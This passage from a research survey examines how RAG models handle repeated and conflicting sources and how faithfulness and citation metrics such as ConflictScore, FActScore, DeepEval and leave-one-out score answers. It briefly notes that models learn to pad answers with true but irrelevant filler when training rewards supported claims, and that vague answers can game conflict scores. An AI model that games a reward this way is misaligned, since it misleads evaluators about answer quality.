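Five copies left the 8B model where it was, at about 72%, while five genres raised it to 88%. Paraphrases made little difference either. (Ross and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a passage also left correctness unchanged.)

The last column suggests that the gain from five agreeing documents comes mostly from the encyclopedia article among them, rather than from models trusting an answer more when several documents support it. A five-genre prompt always includes an encyclopedia article, whereas only about a fifth of the single documents were encyclopedia articles. Gemma did about as well with one encyclopedia article alone as with all five genres together, and for the 8B model, the article accounts for most of the gain. Social media posts were the hardest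 to use, with the 8B model answering only 61.9% of questions from them.

The rest of the gain could come from having more chances. If the 8B model's failures on the five genres were unrelated, it would fail on all five only 0.1% of the time:

0.230 × 0.303 × 0.154 × 0.234 × 0.381 ≈ 0.001.

Some questions are hard whatever the document, so the real failures surely overlap, and a model that finds the answer once may still write something else. But 99.9% is so far above the observed 87.8% that extra chances to find the answer could explain the whole improvement without any corroboration.

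Ross and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection, that an added document might contain the exact words of the answer. They retested the 8B model on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording. It got 41.7% right with one document, 42.9% with five copies and 64.7% with five genres. This rules out exact wording as the explanation, but not ease of reading. GPT-4o could answer from every one of these documents, while the 8B model could answer from well under half of them, so the 8B model had a lot of room to benefit from another try.

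A smaller problem is that each question came from one particular document, and a prompt with more documents is more likely to include that one. GPT-4o's grades hardly depended on this, but a 1B model might be more sensitive to how closely the question matches the text.

A cleaner test of corroboration would compare how well the model answers each question from the five-genre prompt with how well it answers from the single best document for that question. If it did no better with all five, their agreement would not have helped.

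### Why the three experiments disagree

Naphade found that paraphrases change more answers than distinct documents do, while Ross and colleagues found that only distinct documents help. Most of this contradiction disappears once we separate finding an answer in the documents from deciding whether to accept it.

In Ross and colleagues' test, nearly all the difficulty is in finding the answer, since the model has no rival answer to reject and no prior opinion to overcome. If it misses the fact in one passage, it can miss it again in four more copies, but a different document may state the fact more plainly. In Schuster and colleagues' test, finding an answer is trivial because a table states it, so the model only has to choose between rival answers. Naphade's test is also mostly about choosing, as the documents argue openly for "yes" or "no". Repetition matters in these two tests because it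 affects how much weight the model gives a claim.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Schuster's and Ross's experiments both tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and these models gained nothing from copies in one experiment but followed them in the other. Schuster and colleagues found the effect at every size up to 72 billion parameters. Naphade found that larger models change their answers less in response to documents of any kind. The fitted curve implies that a model with 70 billion parameters shifts about a third less than one with 1 billion, but it explains less than half of the variation among the ten models. Resisting all evidence is also much less useful than discounting only the copies.

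The experiments also measure different kinds of success. Ross and colleagues had an answer key. Naphade used contested questions, and Schuster and colleagues chose facts that were equally plausible, so neither study can show that repetition made answers worse. If widely copied claims are usually true, a model that follows them will often be right, but for a bad reason. This approach fails when a false claim spreads further than its correction, or when somebody deliberately publishes many copies of a false claim.

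Repetition matters even when no document contradicts the claim. Metales and colleagues asked models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. The models were given invented news reports supporting each claim and nothing opposing it. The table shows the share of claims the models accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical, with a note that they share one source |
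|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Here the models had to decide whether to believe the claim. Copies made a large difference to the two smaller models, even though every report agreed. Part of this effect came from the outlets' names. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. More copies weren't always more persuasive, since phi4's acceptance fell back to 50% with ten. The reason for this drop is unclear.

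Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so repetition could add little. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar pattern in research agents. On average, they reached the false conclusion in 54.7% of cases with one misleading document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Double counting is a secondary problem for systems that accept a single source so readily.

### Can newer models count sources?

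Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded reports more often than identical ones, and rejected every claim when given a note that the reports shared a source. These results suggest at first that it mistakes repetition for independent support, but correctly counting the reports as one source would have returned its acceptance rate to the 64% it had for one report, not to zero. The note also made it reject every *true* claim about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

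The newest models can account for dependence between reports, at least when they are given the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source were correlated. The researchers then calculated how much weight each model had given to three agreeing reports. For a correlation of 0.3, the correct weight is 1.702. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 1.702. For a correlation of 0.6, the correct weight is 1.274, and both models were just as close.

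Two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did much worse. When three reports were worth exactly one, Haiku treated them as about 2.9. At the middle levels, Luna gave three reports less weight than a single one deserves. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from the reasoning as much as from the models. That would fit the suspicion that the instruction to reason came too late in Naphade's prompt.

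This is a probability exercise, though, and retrieved web pages don't come with stated correlations. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used short scenarios with conflicting sources instead. Changing whether reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. It moved GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1 point, so a newer model isn't necessarily more sensitive to independence. In another test, GPT-6 Sol always chose the source with the better track record, which is a defensible criterion but a different one from independence.

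A test using medical papers comes closer to what a RAG system handles. One clinical trial often produces several papers, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count the papers or the trials. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, GPT-5.5 first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

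GPT-5.5 never mistook exact repeats for new evidence. When asked directly which of the two papers came from an independent study, it answered correctly every time for all three treatments in the original test. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 runs.

Showing GPT-5.5 the trial identifiers and telling it to combine evidence by trial reduced this error from four runs in five to none on two further treatments. The model still counted the truly independent trial. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error in every run with or without the instruction. Five treatments are a small sample, and medicine suits this approach unusually well because trials have registration numbers. Ferry dates that a travel site copied from the local newspaper, for example, have no such identifier.

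## How can an answer be judged faithful when its sources disagree?

To measure an answer's faithfulness, most evaluators split it into atomic claims, check each one against the retrieved documents, and report the share that the documents support. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the result depends on the evaluator's rule for such cases, which is often unstated.

### One answer, three scores

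Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this method its best-known form. They asked language models for biographies and compared every atomic fact with Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is

FActScore = (facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the answer).

ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. People did the checking in the main study, but automated versions use either an LLM judge or an entailment model, a fairly small network trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

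The formula assumes that pieces of information in the source "do not conflict or overlap with each other". This assumption is reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, they traced only one to an inconsistency in Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the assumption. The assumption is much less safe for web search, which returned conflicting answers to a quarter of the unambiguous questions in the QACC dataset.

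Suppose a search about the invented Kestrel Bay ferry returns more documents than before, and the answer makes three claims. The table shows which claims pass under each of three possible rules.

| Claim | Documents for | Documents against | Any support is enough | More for than against | None may contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry stopped in March 2011 | 3 | 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
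| It carried cars | 4 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The fare for a car was £3 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Share that passes** | | | **1.0** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

The same answer is perfectly faithful, mostly faithful or mostly unfaithful, depending on the rule.

The first and last rules are both in use. The judge's instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing company question-answering systems, define an unsupported claim as one that no retrieved chunk supports, so a single supporting chunk is enough. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), a dataset of claims about climate change, labels a claim as supported only if at least one piece of evidence supports it and none refutes it, and labels mixed cases "disputed". A majority rule falls between these two, but it counts copied documents as separate evidence. If two of the three documents giving March 2011 copied the third, and the two giving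 October 2012 are independent, then October 2012 has two independent sources and March 2011 has only one.

### Counting the disputed claims

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, count disputed claims instead of forcing each one to pass or fail. An LLM compares every claim with every document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. If claim i has sᵢ supporting and cᵢ contradicting documents, and the answer has n claims, the two scores are

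CS-C = (number of claims with sᵢ > 0 and cᵢ > 0) / n

CS-R = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ / (sᵢ + cᵢ).

CS-C is the share of claims that are disputed, which is 2/3, or 0.67, for the ferry answer. CS-R also reflects how evenly the documents divide on each claim, and for the same answer it is (2/5 + 0/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.30. Lower is better for both. Removing the two copies from the first claim would raise CS-R to 0.39 and leave CS-C unchanged, so only CS-R depends on how often a claim has been copied.

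To test whether a model can detect disputed claims, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents from four existing datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 90% of the real conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real, which combine to an F1 score of 0.94. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

These figures cover only the labelling step. ConflictBench supplies the claims, so it doesn't test whether a model splits an answer into claims sensibly or whether readers agree with the final score. Many of the examples are also fairly easy. In AmbigDocs, for instance, an example without conflict has one supporting document and two random ones from other questions. False alarms were more common on contested questions with real web pages. Gemini reported a conflict for 16% of the claims that had none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 29%, although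 there were only 79 such claims.

The researchers inspected 50 of Gemini's errors, about a third of the total, and blamed 28 on wrong or outdated labels in the dataset. If the other errors are similar, Gemini's real accuracy is nearer 97% than the reported 93%. But that correction is generous, because the researchers did not look for cases where Gemini agreed with a wrong label.

Another 11 errors came from documents that contained contradictions. One page on whether cats understand human emotions begins with research suggesting they may, but ends with the claim that there is no scientific evidence for it. The label was "support" and the model chose "contradict". Either is defensible, so checking one document at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem of inconsistent sources.

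### Scores for 2026 models

Liu and colleagues then scored reports by three lower-priced models. For each of 100 contested questions, they gave the model the conflicting web pages and asked for a three-paragraph report on the question's subject. In the "balanced" prompt, they asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts. The "detailed" prompt added rules, such as attributing information to its source. The table gives the CS-C scores.

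| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

With every prompt, about half of the claims were disputed. CS-R was between 0.14 and 0.19, which implies that at most about a third of the documents that took a side on a typical disputed claim were against it. So the models mostly stated the more common view.

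These results don't show that the prompts failed, because ConflictScore can give an honest description of a dispute either its best or its worst score, depending on how the answer is split into claims. The detailed prompt encourages sentences such as "Some sources give March 2011 and others October 2012." If the model that splits the answer keeps this sentence whole, every document supports part of it, and ConflictScore counts partial support as support, so CS-C is 0. If the model splits the sentence into two dates, both claims are disputed and CS-C is 1. The researchers suspect that this explains why detailed instructions didn't help. They compared partial with strict support on 100 examples and found little difference, but those examples were ready-made claims that didn't need to be split.

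They also used ConflictScore to correct answers to TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. Each model chose between two answers using ten Google results. It then scored its own response and answered again, given the detected conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Search results only | Prompt to weigh the evidence | ConflictScore feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
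| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Feedback scored 1 to 2 points higher than the prompt. Among the questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other models changed 2% to 4% of their right answers to wrong ones. These changes aren't random, but some of the gain may come from answering twice. It would have been fairer to compare feedback with asking the models to reconsider without telling them about any conflicts.

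### What ConflictScore gets wrong

One of the answers that the feedback spoiled was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal, but after the feedback it switched to "chewing gum is illegal", because four of the ten pages said so. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so a false page that contradicts a true claim counts as much as any other page. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b assess each page's trustworthiness first, which raised its accuracy from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one question.

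This weakness affects whole categories of questions. When a page is outdated or mistaken, Cattan and colleagues expect the answer to state the correct fact plainly, but ConflictScore treats that fact as disputed. For example, it would treat the newest count of exoplanets as disputed because that count will always contradict last year's pages.

A vague answer scores higher than a precise one. "The ferry stopped in the early 2010s" gets a perfect score because all five documents that give a date support it, but it tells the reader less. Sometimes the vaguer answer is better. In the paper's opening example, a chatbot recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning people with severe allergies. But on a settled question, the same incentive favours inventing a doubt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) creates a related incentive by reporting accuracy on attempted questions only, and notes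 that this measure encourages models not to answer.

Padding also lowers CS-C. Adding seven undisputed facts to the ferry answer would cut its score from 0.67 to 0.20, even though both disputed claims would remain. Padding can also inflate FActScore, and models learn to pad when training rewards them for supported claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant filler in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produced them. With one of the training methods, the reward rose with the amount of filler.

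ConflictScore's most serious gap concerns claims that no document mentions. If the model invents the detail that the ferry was painted green, no document contradicts it, so the claim doesn't count as disputed and CS-C improves from 0.67 to 0.50. CS-C also misses a claim that every document contradicts, because no document supports it. CS-R detects that kind of claim but gives 0/0 for the green paint. An evaluator who uses ConflictScore therefore also needs a score for unsupported claims.

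### A high score without any documents

Some scores called "faithfulness" do not fill that gap. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 250 biomedical questions using five retrieval methods, and also without any documents. The average faithfulness score was higher without documents (0.978) than with any of the retrieval methods (0.893 to 0.902).

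The study used DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library whose faithfulness score depends on whether a claim contradicts the documents. With no documents, a claim has nothing to contradict and passes. Some answers may also have been refusals, because the prompt included an instruction to report insufficient evidence when the passages didn't contain the answer. Bal and Puhan recognize the result as an artefact and recommend reading faithfulness together with answer relevance, which fell from about 0.7 to 0.287 without documents. However, they define faithfulness as support from the documents in their methods section, but as the absence of contradiction when they discuss this result. The green ferry example is faithful under one of these definitions and unfaithful under the other.

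RAGAS, another popular library, scores an answer by the share of its claims that the context supports, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). This catches the green paint but can also penalize a model for admitting that it lacks information. In a small test in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), RAGAS gave all 20 answers less than full marks, including five in which the author found nothing unsupported. It counted even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. DeepEval takes no points off a model that fills such a gap with a guess.

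Reporting separate figures avoids much of this. *EVAR* (2026), a system for reasoning about stories, reports one rate for all unsupported claims and another for those that the evidence contradicts. The difference between the two rates is the share of claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. With several documents, an evaluator would need four groups: claims that are only supported, claims that some documents support and others contradict, claims that are only contradicted, and claims that no document mentions. With the green paint included, the ferry answer has one claim in the first group, two in the second, none in the third and one in the fourth. From these counts, a reader could work out the score under any of these rules except the majority rule, which also needs the number of documents on each side.

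Measures of the documents themselves can have the same flaw as DeepEval's. The rubric in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) requires the judge to withhold a consistency score unless at least two documents make a checkable statement about the same fact. Without this rule, a set of documents could get top marks just because nothing in it was comparable.

### Claims that need two documents

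Checking an answer against one document at a time causes a different error when the documents complement each other. One question in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need two Wikipedia paragraphs, asks which government post the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* once held. One paragraph identifies the actress as Shirley Temple. The other lists her government posts but isn't about the film. Neither paragraph alone supports the full answer, so a checker that reads them separately rejects it, even though the two together establish it.

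Kumar (2026) measured this effect in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, using an entailment model to estimate the probability that a text implied a statement of the correct answer. The probability averaged 0.103 for one of the two needed paragraphs and 0.560 for both together. AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.664 to 0.881.

Having more text doesn't explain the difference. In a test on 200 questions, the right pairs of paragraphs were the shortest but scored 0.540, compared with 0.127 for a needed paragraph with an irrelevant one and 0.025 for two irrelevant ones. The entailment model wasn't generally inaccurate either, since its AUC was 0.951 on questions that a single paragraph answers.

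Two documents can also contradict an answer together when neither does alone. For example, an answer might state that the bridge opened after the ferry stopped, while one document dates the last ferry crossing to March 2011 and another dates the bridge's opening to January 2011.

ConflictScore's rule that partial support counts would accept many claims like the *Kiss and Tell* one that would otherwise be rejected, but it would also accept some false ones. One example is the earlier sentence "The ferry stopped in March 2011 because the new bridge had taken most of its passengers." The newspaper supports the date and the harbour board's report supports the reason, so a judge that follows the rule could label both sources as supporting. The sentence would then count as undisputed, even though the board gave that reason for a closure in October 2012.

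One approach is to break the claim into smaller claims, each of which a single document can support. Kumar split the question in a similar way and checked each paragraph against the sub-question it was meant to answer. For the later steps, AUC rose from 0.546 to 0.840 when the dataset supplied the sub-questions, but only to 0.637 when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them.

### Giving the judge everything at once

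The alternative is to show the judge all the documents together. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on statements that need several pieces of evidence. The judge had to accept a statement when it received all the necessary evidence and reject it when some was missing, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Checker | Science facts: rejects incomplete evidence | Wikipedia claims: accepts complete evidence | Wikipedia claims: rejects incomplete evidence |
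|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (largest) | 83.5% | 45.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 16.8% | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 44.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 68.4% | 85.3% |

The entailment model was strict and rejected more than half of the fully supported Wikipedia claims. Most of the LLMs were too lenient on science facts, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the models filling gaps from their own knowledge. A judge that does this makes the same error it is meant to detect in the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer in strictness to the entailment model than to its own predecessor, so strictness varies between LLMs and an evaluator has to measure it for each judge.

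The science results probably exaggerate the problem. One statement in the data is that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer, and its necessary evidence includes the fact that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth. A judge can reasonably accept the evidence after the researchers remove that fact. The Wikipedia claims are a better test, and the two Claude models and GPT-4o rejected at least two thirds of the incomplete sets of evidence for them.

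When documents conflict, a judge that reads them together may pick a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four models from 2026 on claims from *AVeriTeC* (2023), a fact-checking dataset with four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The models received the evidence for both sides of 150 claims labelled as conflicting. They still chose "supported" or "refuted" for between 21% and 48% of the claims, even though the instructions strongly favoured the conflicting verdict and included three worked examples of it. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, they did so for 59% to 64% of the claims.

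The judges often recognized the conflict when Xu asked about it separately. Two of them identified it in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. This fits Naphade's finding that models can report a disagreement without weighing it properly. The judges also chose a side at broadly similar rates when the evidence was insufficient, so the error was not specific to conflict.

Some of these errors are debatable. One claim in the conflicting group is "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models answered "refuted", and many readers would agree. Xu began an independent check of the labels but did not finish it, so the rates measure how often judges depart from the dataset's policy, which can differ from how often they are wrong.

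Separate checking is therefore better for finding conflicts, and joint checking is better for claims that combine information from several documents. An evaluator could first check each claim against one document at a time, then recheck any claim that no single document settled against all the documents together. This would take longer than separate checking alone, which is already slow because 20 claims and 10 documents require 200 comparisons. Liu and colleagues mention checking all the documents at once as a way to reduce computation, but warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

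### Support from every source can still be too little

Suppose ten trials each find that a drug helps somewhat in adults under 60, and an answer says that the drug works. All ten documents support the claim and none contradicts it, so FActScore and ConflictScore both give the answer full marks, even though it is broader than the evidence.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing" and argue that counting documents for and against can't detect it. Their SmoothScore evaluates only a report's main conclusions. One LLM agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The system groups the findings by topic so that a judge can compare the evidence on each one. The judge rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally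 misleading). A rating of 3 or more means there is a material problem.

One report concluded that three techniques for running AI models more efficiently would together prevent slower responses as models grew. Its sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but none had tested them in combination. This is another case of the complementary-evidence problem, in which the evidence for a combined conclusion is weaker than the separate findings suggest. An evaluator who splits the conclusion into one claim per technique would miss this weakness.

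On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Errors in judging are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but the individual percentages are less certain. Two annotators who scored 73 conclusions gave the same rating 58% of the time, though they were nearly always within one point of each other. When the judge gave a conclusion 3 or more, the first annotator did too in 62% of cases. SmoothScore also leaves much more to the judge's discretion than a count of documents does, so readers can less easily see how much contrary evidence makes a claim too strong.

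### Stating the policy

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* asks evaluators to state their conflict policy and the reference world they check claims against. It also asks what it means when a developer reports 40% fewer hallucinations. For the ferry answer, changing the conflict policy from "none may contradict" to "any support is enough" reduces the number of failed claims from two to none, even though the model and its answer stay the same.

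A stated policy can still be a poor one, and other policies remain possible. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to keep "X is true" distinct from "X is likely true" when they split an answer into claims. But their definition covers a claim about likelihood only if it is specific enough to be false, such as "70% likely", so it excludes an answer that says the ferry "probably" stopped in March 2011. They also accept that open questions have no complete reference world, and suggest using a bounded, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. For web search, that would mean saving the pages each answer was based on.

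*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system with a stated policy for conflicting sources. An LLM judge gives a verdict on the claim and records which passages support it and which contradict it. If the judge has recorded passages on both sides, an ordinary program then replaces any verdict other than "conflicting evidence" with "not enough information". This would overrule a judge that noted the conflict but still picked a side, as Xu's judges may have done. However, it also means that one false passage can block a correct verdict.

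## Which document does an answer rest on?

A citation can mislead if the cited document doesn't support the claim, or if it does but the model took the claim from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. A reader who checks this citation will find nothing wrong. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

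A reader who only wants to verify a fact needs a document that supports the answer. Whether the model used that document matters more when the document changes. If the harbour board corrects its report on the invented Kestrel Bay ferry, an answer that depended on the report should change too, while one that came from the model's parametric knowledge will stay the same.

### Does the cited document support the claim?

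Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test of support called "Attributable to Identified Sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s." The evaluator first fills in whatever the statement leaves to context. In one of their examples, a system replies that George Harrison "was 25 years old", referring to his age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, even though the reader has to do the subtraction.

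The test still works when documents disagree, because it checks each claim against a named source. "According to the newspaper, the ferry stopped in March 2011" is true, and so is "According to the harbour board, it stopped in October 2012." But an answer that cites only the newspaper also passes, even though it leaves out the board's conflicting date.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two measures on this test:

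citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need a citation)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

Suppose an answer about the ferry cites the newspaper (A), the travel site (B) and the harbour board (C).

| Statement | Cited | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry stopped in March 2011. | A, B | Yes, by both |
| A new bridge had taken most of its passengers. | C | Yes |
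| It carried 40 cars. | B | No, only A mentions this |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 3/4. Neither score penalizes the answer for omitting the dispute over the date, even though the answer cites C, which gives a different date.

Citations that each support part of a statement count towards precision only if together they support all of it. This rule handles complementary documents better than ConflictScore's, which counts any partial support. The first rule would reject the earlier sentence that blames the bridge for a closure in March 2011, since A and C together don't establish that cause.

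### Do automatic checks carry over?

Liu and colleagues had people make these judgments, but most evaluators now use software. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments on 1,610 generated statements from four datasets. The table shows the AUC of four of the scorers on two of the datasets. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

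| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MiniCheck (trained to check support) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The scorer that did best on short claims, an entailment model, was close to guessing on LFQA, a dataset of long answers. Answer length doesn't fully explain this, because the same model came first on HAGRID, which also has long answers. None of the eight scorers stayed within the margin of error of the best one on all four datasets.

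A developer might choose the scorer with the best average on existing datasets and apply it to a new one. In the audit, this gave an AUC that was on average 0.172 lower than that of the best scorer for the new dataset. With MiniCheck used on every dataset, the gap was 0.044. An LLM judge avoided the worst failures, but it wasn't always the best, cost about 100 times as much and could give different verdicts on the same statement. The audit covers verdicts on single statements, so it doesn't show whether a poor scorer would also rank whole systems in the wrong order.

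### Good support from the wrong sources

An answer can represent its sources accurately and still cite the wrong ones. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. Each question came from a real paper, whose reference list served as the correct set of sources. The model either received those sources or had to rely on a search.

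When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source, the cited sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both conditions. But it cited 60% of the correct papers when it received them and only 40% when it relied on the search. In the second case, about a third of the papers it cited weren't on the list. Longer extracts improved support but didn't help the model cite more of the correct papers. (Chaganti calls the share of correct papers cited "citation recall", which is a different quantity from the one defined above.)

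"Wrong" is slightly too strong, since a paper missing from one reference list may be just as good a source. The support scores also came from an entailment model, the kind of scorer that failed on LFQA. With a second checker, longer extracts still helped, but the two conditions were only roughly equal.

### Removing a document to see whether it mattered

To find out whether a model used a document, researchers usually remove it, run the model again and measure how much the answer changes. They call this leave-one-out. If U(S) is a score for the answer based on a set of documents S, such as the probability of the original answer, then document i gets

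LOOᵢ = U(all documents) − U(all documents except i).

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) notes that scoring a document by the effect of removing it gives too little credit to documents with the same evidence. Suppose the retrieved set contains only A and B, and either is enough for the model to answer "March 2011". Removing just one of them doesn't change the answer, so both score 0, although the model needs at least one of them to give that answer.

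The Shapley value, which Yang and colleagues used to measure the influence of the first passage, avoids this by averaging each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. If A comes first, it raises U from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, it raises U from 0 to 1 and A adds nothing. Each document therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

| Situation | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
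|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| The answer needs both | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only A has the answer | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The Shapley value gives the same result for redundant documents as for complementary ones, so an evaluator needs both measures to tell these apart. It also rewards copying. If A's publisher posts a second copy, each of the three documents gets 1/3, and that publisher's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This would be a problem for Patel and colleagues, who aim to pay publishers for their contribution to AI answers.

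Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because ten documents give 1,024 subsets to test, compared with 11 runs for leave-one-out. MaxShapley avoids the reruns by having an LLM score how well each document supports each key point of the finished answer, then dividing the credit according to those scores. This takes much less computing, but the scores don't show whether the generator used the documents. If it had taken the date from parametric knowledge, A and B would still share the credit.

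Parametric knowledge acts like another redundant document that researchers can't remove. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), leave-one-out barely separated claims based on a document from claims based on memory, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Removing all the documents at once worked somewhat better (0.62 to 0.75).

Benchmarks can hide the errors that leave-one-out makes when an answer is repeated. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure for building test questions that masks each part of a page in turn and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose answer was repeated, so a benchmark built this way contains too few of the cases that leave-one-out gets wrong.

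### What happens when a passage appears twice

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested removal and duplication on the same questions. They gave Qwen3 8B five passages for each of 200 questions from HotpotQA and asked it to report which passages it had used. They then took one passage, usually one the model had reported using, and either removed it, replaced it with a passage on a related topic that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy.

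To measure how much the model's behavior changed, they computed

D = 0.5 · J + 0.3 · (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 · |change in confidence|,

where J is 0 if the model reports using the same passages as before and 1 if it reports entirely different ones.

| Change | Correct answers | Average D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 0 |
| Passage removed | 28.5% | 0.632 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0% | 0.637 |
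| Passage duplicated | 58.5% | 0.074 |

Duplication did not change accuracy at all, but it changed which passages the model reported using. The shift was small but too consistent to be chance, and GPT-5.2 showed a shift of almost the same size (0.077) on 100 questions. It isn't clear that repetition caused the shift. A longer prompt might have had the same effect, and none of the three changes tested this by adding an unrelated passage.

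Jain and Vedam also tested 51 questions for which the model had at least two of the necessary passages. Removing one passage lowered the match with the reference answer by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. In seven cases, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer fail. Jain and Vedam call this a "strong complementary pattern", but it indicates redundancy, as in the table of Shapley values above. If the passages had been complementary, removing either one would have spoiled the answer.

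### Can a model name the document it used?

Asking the model which document its answer rests on would be much easier than leave-one-out, but Llama 3.1 70B named the correct document for 26% of the questions when Naphade tested it. The test used 200 questions from GroupQA, the dataset of contested yes-or-no questions. The model received all the documents for a question and had to name the one whose removal would change its decision the most. The correct answer was the document whose removal moved the probability of "yes" furthest, as measured by leave-one-out.

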